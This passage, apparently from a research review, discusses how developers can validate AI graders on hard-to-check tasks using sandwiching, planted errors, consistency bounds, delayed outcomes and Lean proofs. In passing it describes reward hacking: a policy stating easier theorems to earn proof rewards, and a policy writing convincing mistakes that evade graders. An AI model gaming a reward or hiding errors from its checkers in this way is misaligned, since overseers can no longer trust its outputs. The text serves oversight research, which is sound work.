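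If an expert rules out one of four options on each question, a model that chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time is 70% accurate. With 200 of these labels, the margin of error on the accuracy is about 12 points, compared with about 6 for 200 ordinary labels.

The study tested its approach on popular benchmarks, but in real use, experts may not rule out wrong options at random. If they rule out the obviously wrong ones, a strong model will almost never choose those, so its estimated accuracy will be close to 100% even if it often chooses subtler wrong answers.

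### Model help and sandwiching

Experts can also ask a model to explain an output, look for faults or check its sources. A sandwiching experiment tests whether such help works, using a task that experts can still judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the design, in which a non-expert supervises a model that can do the task but may not do what the person wants. Experts take no part in the supervision but provide the standard for judging how well it went.

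The accuracy of non-experts who have a model's help should be compared with the accuracy of the model alone. Suppose non-experts answer 50% of questions correctly, the model 80%, and non-experts with the model's help 82%. The non-experts gain 32 points with help, but they would have gained 30 by copying the model's answers.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used this design and found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or people working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two later studies in which the assisted groups had no overall advantage. In the second study, participants were more committed and could search the internet freely, but a more structured form of help still did no better than simple access to a model's advice. The model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement, but the models people most need help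 supervising will often be highly accurate too.

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An expert who reads a model's verdict before labeling may do the same, checking the faults it lists without looking for others. If the model overlooks invented citations, the expert may overlook them too. If a related grader also misses them, testing it against the expert's labels would count the shared mistake as agreement.

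To detect this, the developer can have other experts label a random subset without the model's help. Suppose two experts label the same 200 answers, one with help and one without, and disagree on 40 of them. The unassisted expert rejects 30 answers that the assisted expert accepts, and the assisted expert rejects the other 10. Help has therefore raised the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. This doesn't establish who was right, since the model may have helped the assisted expert avoid mistakes that the unassisted expert made. A third expert should review the 40 answers without knowing which verdicts were made with help.

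The subset has to be random, because an assisted expert who has missed a fault has no reason to send the answer for a second look. If the unassisted labels are more accurate, the developer can treat the assisted labels like an automated grader's labels and correct them with PPI. But if experts can't find a fault with or without help, both groups will accept the answer and comparing their labels won't reveal the fault.

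### From easier tasks to harder ones

A developer can also validate a grader on tasks that experts can label and then use it on harder ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can't measure performance on the hard tasks directly, and so has to predict how far the results from easier tasks will carry over.

Developers can at least test the prediction on levels of difficulty that experts can label. Suppose experts can label four levels, and the grader's J is 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64 on the first three. A straight line predicts 0.56 on the fourth. If 200 labels at that level give 0.30, the developer shouldn't trust a prediction for the fifth. If they give 0.55, the prediction was close on one level, but the measured value has a margin of error of about 0.11. The fifth level may also differ in kind. For example, it may be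 the first where the policy can write mistakes that look convincing to an expert.

Two studies of research judgment show how much results can depend on the task. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' score, defined as the best human attempt on each problem, with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the other study, its predecessor, Opus 5, did no better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers preferred. Someone who validated a grader's research judgment on problems like Sherburn's could easily overestimate how well it would judge proposals.

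The two tests differ in feedback as well as in how easily people can check the answers. Models in *TasteVal* could learn from each experiment before designing the next, while models judging proposals got no feedback. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the gap arose because one test's answers are harder to check.

### Planting errors in sound work

If nobody can say how many faults a piece of work has, a developer can instead take work that experts trust and add a fault to it. A good grader should score the altered version lower than the original. Programmatic gold in crowdsourcing is based on the same idea. Adding a fault takes much less expert time than searching unfamiliar work for faults.

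The developer also has to test the grader on the originals. A grader that rejects 80% of the altered versions but also rejects 50% of the originals has a J of only 0.30. The originals must be sound, or some of the grader's rejections of them will be correct.

The best example among the studies covered so far is Alexander's data science projects, where the graders barely marked down a wrong main result and one gave full marks to a project with made-up data. These were serious faults, and teaching assistants routinely mark this kind of work, so there is little reason to expect the same graders to do better on work that experts find difficult.

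Success is harder to interpret. Planted errors include only those somebody thought of, and they may stand out because they don't fit the rest of the work. For example, a changed number in a table may contradict the text. A policy's own mistakes may be consistent with the rest of the argument, since the policy wrote it around them. One precaution is to have the policy rewrite the whole piece after planting the error, then confirm that the error is still there.

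### Checking whether a grader contradicts itself

Some mistakes are visible without any gold label. If a grader gives a 70% chance that an experiment will succeed and a 50% chance that it will fail, at least one of those figures is wrong. Likewise, if it prefers one of two proposals but prefers the other when their order is swapped, at least one of those judgments is wrong.

Such contradictions put an upper limit on accuracy. When a grader reverses its choice, at most one of its two verdicts can be right, so

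average accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of pairs reversed) / 2

In the German hospital study, graders reversed their choice on 17% to 34% of pairs of discharge summaries, so their average accuracy could have been at most 83% to 91%. They matched the expert majority about half the time or less, so this limit was correct but far too high to show how inaccurate they were.

Baig and colleagues found that models whose stated probabilities moved more when the order changed also tended to match researchers less often. This only weakly supports using consistency to compare graders, because nearly all the models matched researchers at rates within the range expected from guessing.

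A grader can pass every such test and still be wrong, like the consistent but inaccurate grader in *PROBE*. Training a grader to be consistent could make matters worse, because the grader can remove a contradiction by repeating the wrong answer.

### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes a later outcome can serve as the label. A grader can predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and the developer can compare the prediction with the result. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test that does this with 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet published. The developer doesn't have to wait for the results because they already exist, and they are unlikely to be in the models' training data because they are unpublished. But with only 21 results, a grader's accuracy would have a margin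 of error of about 20 percentage points.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but were much worse at matching its specific approaches. Publications provide plentiful labels, but they record what researchers chose to do, which isn't always what was worth doing, so a proposal that was ahead of its field would score badly.

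Outcomes contain errors as well. A replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss one real effect in five on average, and a good bet can lose. The developer also sees results only for work that somebody carried out. If a grader helped choose which proposals to fund, the ones it wrongly rejected never produce an outcome, so the developer can't see those mistakes. Funding a few rejected proposals at random would reveal some of them.

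The longest delays are the hardest to handle. A grader that judges plans for controlling future AI systems may be retired years before anyone learns whether the plans worked, and the answer may be of little use by then.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a proof-checking program can do part of the expert's job. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, so an accepted proof establishes that the formal statement is true. The result doesn't depend on how long or persuasive the proof is, or on whether a person could follow it.

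People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, a checker will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Definitions can mislead too. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. A policy that writes its own formal statements and earns a reward for each accepted proof can gain by stating something easier than the original problem. An expert therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, though usually not the proof.

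Checked proofs used as gold labels can supply plenty of true theorems for testing whether a grader rejects too much, but fewer reliable examples for testing whether it accepts too much. Suppose a grader judges arguments written in ordinary English, and the developer has a model translate them into Lean. If Lean accepts a translation, the theorem is true, but the translation may have filled a gap in the English argument. If nobody manages a translation, the argument may still be right, so the developer needs other evidence to show that an argument is wrong, such as a counterexample or a planted error.

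Proof checkers can't grade most of the tasks in this section. A checker can confirm a theorem about a simplified model of an AI system, but experts still have to judge whether the model resembles the real system.

### How far the indirect checks carry over

There is some evidence that results from easier or earlier tests carry over. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training experiments (2026), the grader that agreed best with a reference panel on the untrained policy's answers led to less exploitation throughout training, as judged by the panel. When Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adjusted a grader's scores using labels on one policy, the adjustment worked on three of four other policies. Neither study tested tasks where the reference labels themselves were unreliable.

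Bowkis and colleagues argue that this last step is the dangerous one, because human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct on tasks that are hard to supervise. Systematic mistakes can then go undetected and mislead a whole research program. Jiapeng Li's coding study (2026) found a milder version of this problem on tasks with automatic tests, where graders were more likely to accept failed fixes from stronger agents. A grader validated only on the weaker agents would probably have looked safer than it was.

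The evidence for using indirect checks to reject graders is stronger than the evidence for using them to approve graders. Any good grader should catch obvious planted errors and rarely contradict itself, so failing at either is a reason to reject a grader. But a grader that passes may still make errors that none of the checks can reveal.

Adding more checks helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each of five checks misses 20% of faulty outputs. If the misses are independent, only about 0.03% of faulty outputs get through all five. If half of each check's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 10% get through. Measuring each check separately would give the same 20% miss rate in both cases.
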